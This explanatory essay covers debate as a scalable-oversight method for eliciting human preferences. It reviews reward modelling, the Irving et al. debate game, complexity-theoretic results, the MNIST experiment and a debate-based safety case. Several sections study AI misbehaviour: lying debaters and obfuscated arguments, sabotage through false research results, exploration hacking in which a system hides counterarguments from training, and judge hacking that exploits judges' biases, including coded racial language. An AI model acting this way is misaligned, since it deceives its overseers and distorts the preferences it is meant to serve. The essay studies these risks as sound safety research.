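# Using debate to elicit and represent human preferences on hard questions

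## Asking people what they want, and what a debate adds

In AI research, debate is a method for getting a person's judgement on a question too hard for them to answer alone. Two debaters, usually AI systems, argue for opposing answers. A judge, usually human, reads the arguments and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on goals that people can neither write down as rules nor easily check. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

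Researchers have mostly studied debate as a way to find the truth. Debate can also be used to ask people what they want, but it is harder to assess for this purpose because nobody knows for certain what another person prefers. Some expect the exchange of arguments to improve the judge's decision, while others expect it to favor the more persuasive debater. If people partly form their preferences while answering, a debate may also shape the preferences it is meant to measure.

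### How developers collect preferences

Developers usually find out what people want from an AI system by showing them two of its outputs and asking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they use these choices in training. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect people's choices between pairs of its answers. They then use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score higher. The method uses comparisons because most people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly record only which answer was preferred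 and discard how strongly.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula turns the difference of 1 into 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 of a hundred raters should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. To fit the model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice people made. The penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B, so a run of votes for B would narrow the gap between the scores and eventually put B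 ahead. Outside chatbots, *RENEW* (2026) uses the formula to improve a system's predictions of how its surroundings will behave.

These comparisons are only relative. As Lambert points out, the winning answer in a pair may be wrong, so long as the other one is worse, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Hard questions pose a further problem because the formula has no term for why a rater chose an answer. If 73 raters in a hundred prefer A because it is longer, the fitted gap is about one point, the same as if they had checked both answers and found A more accurate. Raters favour answers that are longer, tidily formatted and in agreement with what they already believe. Their preferences can also shift as they label more examples, while the usual fitting procedure treats every choice as independent of the last.

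When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often reward correctness directly instead of asking people to compare answers. They still rely on people's choices for tasks that no program can check.

### Why direct answers fail

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, as in Irving and colleagues' example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. For the remaining tasks, people cannot even recognise good performance, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or its flaw too subtle to see. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, mentions an AI system that works in computer security and another that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues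 expect this difficulty to affect human feedback more widely as AI systems match or exceed human abilities.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why a direct question may get a poor answer, one of which is bias. A quick reply mostly reflects fast, heuristic thinking, when the questioner also wants some slow deliberation, and it carries prejudices such as favouring one's own group. They cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers and randomly assigned them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name alone significantly changed the chance of a reply. The employers' decisions expressed preferences, but perhaps not ones they would defend aloud.

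People may also lack the knowledge to answer. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice depends on medicine and law, and the person answering may know neither. Some questions need more specialities than any one person has. People's capacity to reason is also limited. Someone asked to pick the best transit system for a city could have every relevant document and still be unable to work through the alternatives.

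The remaining reason is that the correct answer sometimes depends on the community, so researchers have to ask the right people and word the question correctly. In a trust game, one player, the investor, gives money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to return. The right thing may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another. A researcher could discover a community's answer by asking earlier players there how much a trustee should return, but not by asking them how much most trustees do return.

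These failures do not all have the same remedy. A debater can supply a missing fact in one sentence. An argument can reduce the computation a judge has to do if it leads to a step small enough to check. Pointing out a bias helps only if the judge is willing to give it up. A judge from outside a community can learn what it expects through debate only if someone in the debate knows and the judge has reason to believe them.

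### Three kinds of hard question

A hard question here is one that the judge cannot answer reliably alone. The answer may be one that the experimenters know but hide from the judge, one that nobody can check yet, or one that depends entirely on what people value.

Experimenters can create hidden-answer questions at will. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. This information gap stands in for the situation that debate's designers have in mind, in which the AI system thinks better than the judge rather than just knowing more. Before the arguments began, the judge was close to undecided in 91 per cent of the debates, giving each answer a probability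 between 45 and 55 per cent.

Irving and Askell report an informal debate at OpenAI on how fast quantum computers can solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether some setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. There was no proven answer to check the verdict against. Both debaters knew the field and held the same opinion on the question, but one of them had to lie. A verdict against the liar therefore matched the opinion of two experts, which is good evidence that it was correct but not proof.

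Questions of value, such as whether to interview a job applicant or where to spend a holiday, usually involve facts too, as Irving and Askell stress. People often change their minds about a holiday because they learn a fact about the destination.

These differences affect how debate can be tested. If the answer is known but hidden from the judges, an experimenter can count how often they get it right. If the answer is unproven, the experimenter must rely on expert opinion or wait. If the question is about values, there may be no standard to check the judges against beyond the people concerned. Irving and Askell acknowledge that they want debate for questions where no other source of truth exists, and that without such a source nobody can measure whether the debate worked. They propose starting with questions whose answers are known and moving gradually towards values. That plan depends on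 whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which they list as an open question.

### What a person would prefer on reflection

If a first answer is not good enough, the questioner needs some idea of what a better one would be. A considered preference is what a person would prefer after becoming aware of the relevant facts, arguments and biases.

This idea has a precursor in philosophy called reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgements agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces it to John Rawls, who proposed in 1971 that people should start from judgements they make when well informed, calm and without a personal stake. They then look for general principles that would explain those judgements, and where the two conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing. For example, someone who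 believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one should lie to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding, has to revise one of those beliefs. In its demanding form, reflective equilibrium requires the person to have considered every plausible principle and all the arguments for it, and Rawls himself doubted that anyone could reach it.

Irving and Askell use the name a little differently from Rawls, who describes work that people do on their own opinions. They describe the answer a person would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. They would call an AI system aligned with that person if it acted on this hypothetical answer, and they hope that some practical procedure can approximate it.

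They also say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, and quote Sugden's denial that a person is a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing the errors may not reveal a settled set of wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection that one person may have several equilibria, and may reach one or another depending on where the reflection started and how it went. Rawls conceded this. In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and framing of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders reply that a person who knows about order effects can allow for them. That seems optimistic, since the philosophers in the study were as well placed as anyone to try.

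The objection matters in practice for debate, because two debates on the same question, with the arguments in a different order, might leave the same judge with opposite and equally sincere verdicts. The definition of considered preference would not determine which to keep. Irving and Askell think the project survives this problem. They argue that a back-and-forth conversation can make sense even when the judge relies on intuition and emotion, and that when a question depends on disagreements that persist after reflection, an AI system can usually hold off and let people deliberate further. Delay is a sensible response to a possible catastrophe, but it is less useful for someone who has to make an everyday decision soon, such as booking a flight.

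### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define the basic game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that whatever one gains the other loses.

The judge picks the winner by following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Because the payoff is zero-sum, a statement that raises one debater's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent lowers the other's to 30. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to write into the payoff, so the debaters could agree on the same lie and both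 be rewarded. In the game as they first described it, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters generally assign opposing answers to see whether the honest side wins. The debates are for training, and afterwards the system can answer without one. The theoretical case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their running example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge, choosing between two place names, thinks Bali sounds warmer, so Bob would win if the game ended here.

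Alice then says that Bali is out of the question because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of the passport. Bali is still warm and the judge's tastes have not changed, but the judge now chooses Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali.

The judge might have felt quite sure after the opening answers, and again after Alice's objection, but would have been missing something both times. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready. How far to trust the result then depends on the debaters' skill. Bob's reply works only if the trip is more than two weeks away, and if Alice failed to notice this, she would lose a debate she could have won.

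Alice may not change her answer to Hawaii after Bob suggests Bali. Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, so under the rules she loses, even if the judge would have liked Hawaii best. The rule exists for its effect on training. If Alice expects Bob to name any better destination, she can win only by naming the best one at the start.

Irving and Askell retell the example and add another line of argument. The debater for Alaska objects that Bali is far too hot, and the opponent answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The first debater says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but the opponent wins by pointing out that it is January. The passport and the month are facts a judge could look up, whereas the remark about heat is a claim about the judge. It may remind the judge of a settled preference or create one where the judge had none, and the transcript would be the same either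 way.

Irving and Askell distinguish asking people "Do you prefer A or B?" from asking them "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?", which is what happens in a debate. In the holiday case, the judge's answer to the first question reflects both a taste for warm weather and ignorance about passports, and a reward model would learn the mixture as though it were a single preference. The second question makes the reason explicit, so the judge can examine it and an opponent can attack it. But somebody has to choose S. If Alice's objection is the only argument, the judge picks Alaska and is worse off than before hearing it.

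### One adviser instead of two

Researchers call it consultancy when a judge hears from only one side. Michael and colleagues introduced it as the comparison for debate. The judge sees the same question and the same two answers as in a debate but talks to one adviser, the consultant, who must argue for a randomly assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge can question the consultant and decides when to stop. To keep the amount of reading equal, Michael and colleagues allowed the consultant 1,500 characters a turn and each of the two debaters 750.

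They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback. In both, a non-expert deals with one system that knows more and may not be candid, but in consultancy the dishonesty is deliberate. If the person cannot tell true answers from false ones, ordinary training will reward answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar comparison, describing a person's deliberation with a language model as having the structure of consultancy.

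Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 per cent under ordinary consultancy. In one of their own experiments the AI system answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so such a judge would have scored 75 per cent. A method that brought judges to 70 per cent would therefore beat the consultancy baseline but do worse than simply trusting the AI system.

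Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and sees no rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) separates these differences with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer from advisers who never reply to each other. On the holiday question, the judge would read one essay for Alaska that raises the passport objection, and one for Bali by a writer who did not know the passport would come up.

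## The view that debate brings out better judgement

People who expect debate to improve judgement argue mainly that debaters will expose each other's errors. If one debater says something false, the other can win by exposing it, so the judge does not have to find the flaw unaided. Irving and colleagues' central claim in 2018 was that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a debater who plans to lie should expect to lose, and a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

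Based on the central claim, Irving and colleagues also hoped that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could and look for points the other had missed. They hoped that ordinary training methods would get close to that state. They also hoped that an AI system trained this way would be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures, so developers would have little reason to avoid the method. They gave arguments for all of this, but regarded the central claim as something to test separately in each setting.

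Much of the later work comes from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Irving has written about debate from both. UK AISI calls debate "among the most promising candidates" for supervising highly advanced systems. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, introduces a series of posts on debate and says the aim is to train honest AI systems, using theory about where training ends up and experiments on what it produces.

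A short debate can settle a hard question only if the judge can follow arguments they could not have come up with, and if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. The debaters must also foresee which lines of argument would win, because the judge sees only the line they choose and must infer from it how the others would have gone.

### Following an argument one could not have made

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go better than any human, can show a novice the move it would play, but the novice cannot tell whether the move is good. A second copy can then play the best reply, the first copy can answer, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. Irving and colleagues regard this as a debate with the rules of Go as the judge. The example makes debate look a little better than it is, because scoring a Go game requires no judgement.

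A harder example is a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. They agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge with some basic mathematics can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Alice cannot keep rejecting earlier steps, because she said that the lemma was the first mistake.

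Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. People may be poor at checking sentences full of words they do not understand. A judge who can keep three statements in mind may lose track of a hundred, even if each one is simple. Some reasoning also relies on concepts that experts use well but cannot reduce to rules.

Questions that depend on many weak considerations are also difficult to debate. For example, a single decisive inference rarely settles which transit system a city should choose. A debater can summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. This works if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues were not sure that it works otherwise.

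Proponents of this view suppose that once judges pass some threshold of ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate, and that nobody knows whether people are above that threshold. Experimenters can ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If it still swings back and forth over the last few statements, that is a warning sign that the debate has not settled the question. Studies such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) test judges directly.

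### Lying and exposing a lie

Irving and colleagues built a website to test whether lying is hard. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who cannot see it, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that it is a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to say it is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent another lie to defend the previous one, and eventually they disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal.

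Irving and colleagues ran no formal trial, but in informal play, lying was extremely difficult once the debaters knew the game. It was difficult because every statement had to fit a fixed picture and nobody could fake the evidence. A claim that the judge would find Bali too hot can't be checked against a pixel.

Irving and colleagues also found a case where the central claim fails. The question might call for simulating a random process, such as a month of weather in which each day has an even chance of rain. Alice reports rain on all thirty days. Rain on any single day is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the odds against thirty rainy days in a row are about a billion to one. Bob can sometimes find a summary statistic that reveals the deception, but Irving and colleagues doubted that one always exists.

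Dishonest debaters can mislead more easily in natural language than in debates about pixels. UK AISI notes that in earlier OpenAI studies with human participants, malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Some could also win with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate efficiently. Debate therefore does not always bring out better judgement. It may still do so for particular kinds of question under suitable rules, and most theoretical work since 2018 has tried to identify those questions and rules.

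A debater with no good answer can say so instead of bluffing. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank with confidence, and Bob would then have to show that Bali has an advantage that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge should reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise a debater could win any debate by saying "nobody can know".

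### One line of argument out of 1,024

It is not obvious why a judge can safely read one line of argument and skip all the others. Irving and colleagues explain it with a debate about counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173.

Alice must now say how many of the primes lie between 0 and 511 and how many between 512 and 1,023. The true counts are 97 and 75. Alice's counts have to add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 97 and 76, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split the 76 in the same way. Each time Bob points, the range halves, and after ten choices one number is left. If the error was in the upper half every time, that number is 1,023, which Alice has to call prime even though it is 3 times 341.

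Bob's ten two-way choices could have led to any of 1,024 numbers, so there were 1,024 possible lines of argument. The judge followed only one of them, doing ten small additions and a single check. If Alice had said 172 and split it truthfully every time, Bob could not have won along any of them. Doubling the range adds only one more choice, so counting the primes up to a trillion would take about forty choices.

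Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need. They replace the human judge with a computer program, H, whose running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Working alone, H can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI system may first show H a proposed solution, H can also handle NP, the problems whose answers have short proofs that a fast program can check. Boolean satisfiability, the circuit problem that the OpenAI debaters argued over, is in NP. The right inputs may take a very long time to find, but anyone given them can run the circuit and see that its output is true. Irving and colleagues compare NP to ordinary training on human judgements, in which people rate answers they could not have produced.

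In a debate, Alice needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. With more turns, the condition for her to win becomes

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\;\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H rules in her favour on question q. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, optimal debate settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, many problems outside it, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

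The extra reach comes from Bob, because without him Alice would have to prove that she had an answer to everything he might say. If he could choose between two replies at each of ten turns, she would have 1,024 cases to cover. With fifty turns, she would have more than a quadrillion, far too many to write down. In a debate, Bob picks the case he thinks will hurt Alice's argument most, and the judge looks only at that one.

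The theorem is weaker evidence about human judges than it may seem. It assumes that H never makes a mistake, and it lets the designer choose a suitable H for each problem, whereas developers have to work with human judges as they are. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know at every step which half contains the error. If Alice always keeps one half true and Bob guesses, he will catch her about once in 1,024 debates. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to handle all of PSPACE.

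### The digit experiment of 2018

In 2018, AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. They trained a small neural network as the judge, to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 per cent with four.

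In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other, the liar, argued for a false one. They took turns revealing a stroke pixel to the judge, and the winner was the player whose digit the judge then scored higher. Both players used a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, and neither had learned to debate. The experimenters tried all nine false digits on every image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them won.

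They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

An honest player who picks half the pixels should help the judge. More interestingly, that help outweighed the efforts of an opponent who picked the other half to mislead. Making the liar name a digit at the start accounted for about half of the gain with six pixels and more than two thirds of it with four. This requirement keeps the liar from changing its answer, just as the rule against switching keeps Alice from changing hers to Hawaii.

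Most of the lies that still succeeded were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because their rules let players reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player who could see that a digit was a 5 had no way to show the judge the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

The players searched the test images directly and had full access to the judge, so their play was about as close to perfect as possible. The experiment supports the idea that debate between good players favours the truth, at least when players cannot falsify the evidence. It could not test whether training produces such players or whether people make good judges.

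### Human judgement as an oracle

Each MNIST digit has a label, but the only way to learn whether people think a contract clause is fair is to ask them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds this into the theory by treating human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. An AI system carrying out a plan does the routine steps itself and consults the oracle whenever the plan calls for an opinion. Later theoretical work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), uses the same model.

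One reason to use two debaters instead of one is that human judgement is a black box. In 1992 Shamir proved that a single untrusted system can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. His method requires the checker to know the exact rules of the computation, and nobody can write down the rules of human judgement. The theorem does not hold in general for computations that consult a black box, or oracle, but competition between two debaters restores the guarantee.

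Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, though people can disagree about which studies have one. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan, and each time she drops a study she estimates how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75 per cent. The other debater, Bob, checks her work and may stop the debate at any step. Human raters then look at that step alone. Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them agree that the study is flawed, and Bob wins if the share is far from her estimate.

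Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements can stay constant however long the task is. They also prove that the honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which the 2018 theorem did not guarantee.

The number of human judgements a debate needs can be constant and still be large. When people's answers vary from one asking to the next, the number grows with the square of K, which measures how much a slight shift in those answers can change the final result. Even when K is 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of opinion on the disputed step. Proofs of this kind tend to leave their constants loose, and the computer-checked version of this one uses different constants. Even so, the theorem is not a guide to how many judgements a debate would need in practice.

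The protocol works only if the AI system can write out its reasoning in a form that a person with enough time could check. The debaters must also predict people's answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions. In their model each question has a fixed answer, or at least fixed odds of each answer, so the model doesn't cover a person who makes up their mind while reading the debate.

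In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong. Identifying one step among a million takes 20 binary digits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge reads those 20 digits and three more for the disputed step's result and its two inputs, a total of 23 from a transcript of more than a million. For a computation of a trillion steps, the judge would read 43.

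They prove that every problem debate can settle efficiently allows a saving of this kind. However, they count digits read rather than opinions given, and they again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They have not shown whether real language models would achieve the saving, or how many questions about human values would add to the total.

Bob still has to know where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes this requirement. Suppose Alice has to show that most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support a certain assumption. She names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of hitting a false claim, without knowing which ones are false.

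If Alice claims that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of catching it may be as low as one in fifty. Li and colleagues therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses. They think people should distrust any argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and would collapse if one of them changed. But if exactly 50 papers do support the assumption, Alice is telling the truth and still cannot win with this argument.

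Alice can defend her claim about a single paper the same way, by breaking it into smaller claims. If every claim splits into 99 at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 human judgements. If Bob has a one in four chance of following the error at each level, he follows it all the way down in one debate out of 64 on average. About 190 debates, each ending with one human judgement, would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie.

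Li and colleagues prove that, on every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The earlier prover-estimator protocol, in which one debater assigns probabilities to the other's claims, guaranteed honesty only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs about as many consultations as theirs to find the flaw, counting Bob's as well as the judge's. Using substantially fewer would require knowing more about how people judge than can be learned from their answers.

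Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose dropping Bob. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, both with the right incentives, and at least one of them truthful. They show that one untrusted system is enough if the judge spot-checks its work and the conclusion would stand even if a small fraction of the human answers behind it were wrong. If a conclusion holds despite errors in any 1 per cent of the answers, one of their protocols needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many answers there are. The whole computation has to be laid out in advance, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol Alice can break up the question as she goes. Even so, the result weakens the argument that human judgement makes competition necessary, because a second debater may be useful but not essential when a conclusion is robust.

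### Whether training would find the honest strategy

These theorems describe what a skilled honest debater could do, but developers would still have to train one. Irving and colleagues were hopeful because self-play, in which a system practises against itself, had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. The opponent improves at the same pace as the player, so the games get steadily harder. One model can also argue both sides, which partly answers Chen and colleagues' worry about unequal ability.

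But Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play must converge. They describe a cycle that could prevent it, in which both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practice on, forget how to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. It is also unclear whether debaters who play nearly perfectly, which is the best any real system will do, are nearly honest.

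Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theorists analysed debate as a game but largely ignored how debaters learn. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions, knowing only a range of standards the judge might hold. After each debate they hear the verdict but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which two debaters who each try to win never learn to answer correctly, while two who cooperate learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. One of the cooperating debaters, Bob, raises objections in good faith to help the judge reach the right conclusion.

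They also examine what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good method makes roughly one extra mistake for each wrong label. In debate, each wrong verdict can lead to many extra mistakes. On some problems, debaters with a perfect judge need to make only ten mistakes in total, but twenty wrong verdicts can force them to make on the order of 200.

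Lechner and colleagues chose these problems to be difficult, and real questions may be easier. Still, the examples show that "training will produce honest debaters" does not follow from "an honest debater can always win". Of the assumptions in the case for debate, the one about the debaters' foresight now has the least theoretical support.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues tried in 2025 to set out everything a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They used the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI system that does AI research inside a company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is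 sabotage, such as a paper with false results. The developers train the system through debate to be honest, by which Buhl and colleagues mean that it gives correct answers. Their case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. Debaters using those strategies give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small once the system is in use, because the developers go on training it with debates about its actual work.
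4. In this setting, so small a fraction of errors cannot cause a disaster.

The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare the real debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters pursue every argument and counterargument and a judge rules on every path. That would be like reading all 1,024 lines about the primes. They assume that the imaginary debate would mostly reach the truth. The developer then has to prove that the real debate reaches almost the same answers. On a question of values, the real debate would similarly have to be compared with a considered preference, meaning the preference that would result from a deliberation too long for anyone to carry out.

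Buhl and colleagues see ways even the imaginary debate could go wrong. Experienced researchers know some things they cannot defend step by step, such as which projects are promising. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different branches of the argument, and judges who each see only one branch would not notice.

They assume that neither debater can win with an obfuscated argument. They hope the prover-estimator protocol will ensure this, though it gives useful answers only where small errors in the estimator's probabilities do not change the conclusion.

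Training brings a different problem, exploration hacking. A system might avoid trying certain winning moves, such as a counterargument it is trying to hide from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to look for this, but they say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out and call this a major gap. Overall, they judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

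Buhl and colleagues restrict the system to technical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased on technical matters. Even on technical questions, the judges must reward correct answers reliably enough, and so must any AI model that imitates them to save their time. Random errors should cancel out over training, but a bias that many judges share would not. A developer could look for such biases by holding trial debates in mathematics, where the answers are known, although judges who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest things for the developer to secure.

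## The view that debate rewards the more persuasive side

Sceptics of debate worry that debaters will learn to exploit biases that judges share. Developers reward a debater for winning the verdict, even when the judge is wrong. A debater cannot learn to cause random mistakes, but if the judge tends to trust whoever uses more technical terms, a debater who uses them will win more often, and training will reinforce the habit whether or not the debater is right. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, rather than by being right, is called judge hacking.

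A system can favor persuasive arguments over true ones without intending to deceive anyone. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell note that an AI system trained on human data may have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. For instance, it might learn to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because judges find them more convincing that way.

Some of these tricks help a liar more than an honest debater, even when both know them. When one model argues both sides, both debaters learn the same tricks, and a judge who reads two cases full of technical terms may still prefer the true one. But suppose the judge goes by the number of reasons on each side. An honest debater can offer only the advantages that Bali really has, while a liar can keep making them up. The opponent can expose the inventions, but each exposure uses up words and helps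 only if the judge then counts the lie against the liar.

Judge hacking is especially hard to detect when the question is what somebody wants. If a judge convicts the wrong suspect in a detective story, anyone who has read the ending can see the mistake. But if a judge chooses Bali only because the debater for Bali spoke last, the developers have no known answer to check the choice against, so they would record a preference for Bali and train on it.

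### A threshold for judges

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Debate could reduce bias in the verdicts of judges who are willing to adjust once somebody points their bias out. Other judges can check facts but do not know where to look, and an honest debater can direct them. But some judges may be happy to hear statements that reinforce their prejudices. Debate could make their verdicts more prejudiced than a direct question would, and a debater's best strategy might then be "quite malicious".

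Employers in the résumé study were swayed by applicants' names, so Irving and Askell propose an experiment that adds a few steps of debate to the question of whether to call an applicant back. The result could go either way. A debater who argued against someone because of their name might sound obviously racist, which would lead at least some judges to drop the bias. That depends on the judge recognising the prejudice and being unwilling to act on it. A debater who talked about "fitting in with the team" might appeal to the same prejudice without the judge noticing.

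If the amplifier model is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. More skilful debaters would help those judges but do more harm to judges below the threshold, so progress in AI would not by itself make debate safer.

Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and doubt it for two reasons. There may be a very large middle region where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold may also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. For example, the same person might be well above the threshold for a dispute about passport rules but well below it for one about who deserves a job interview.

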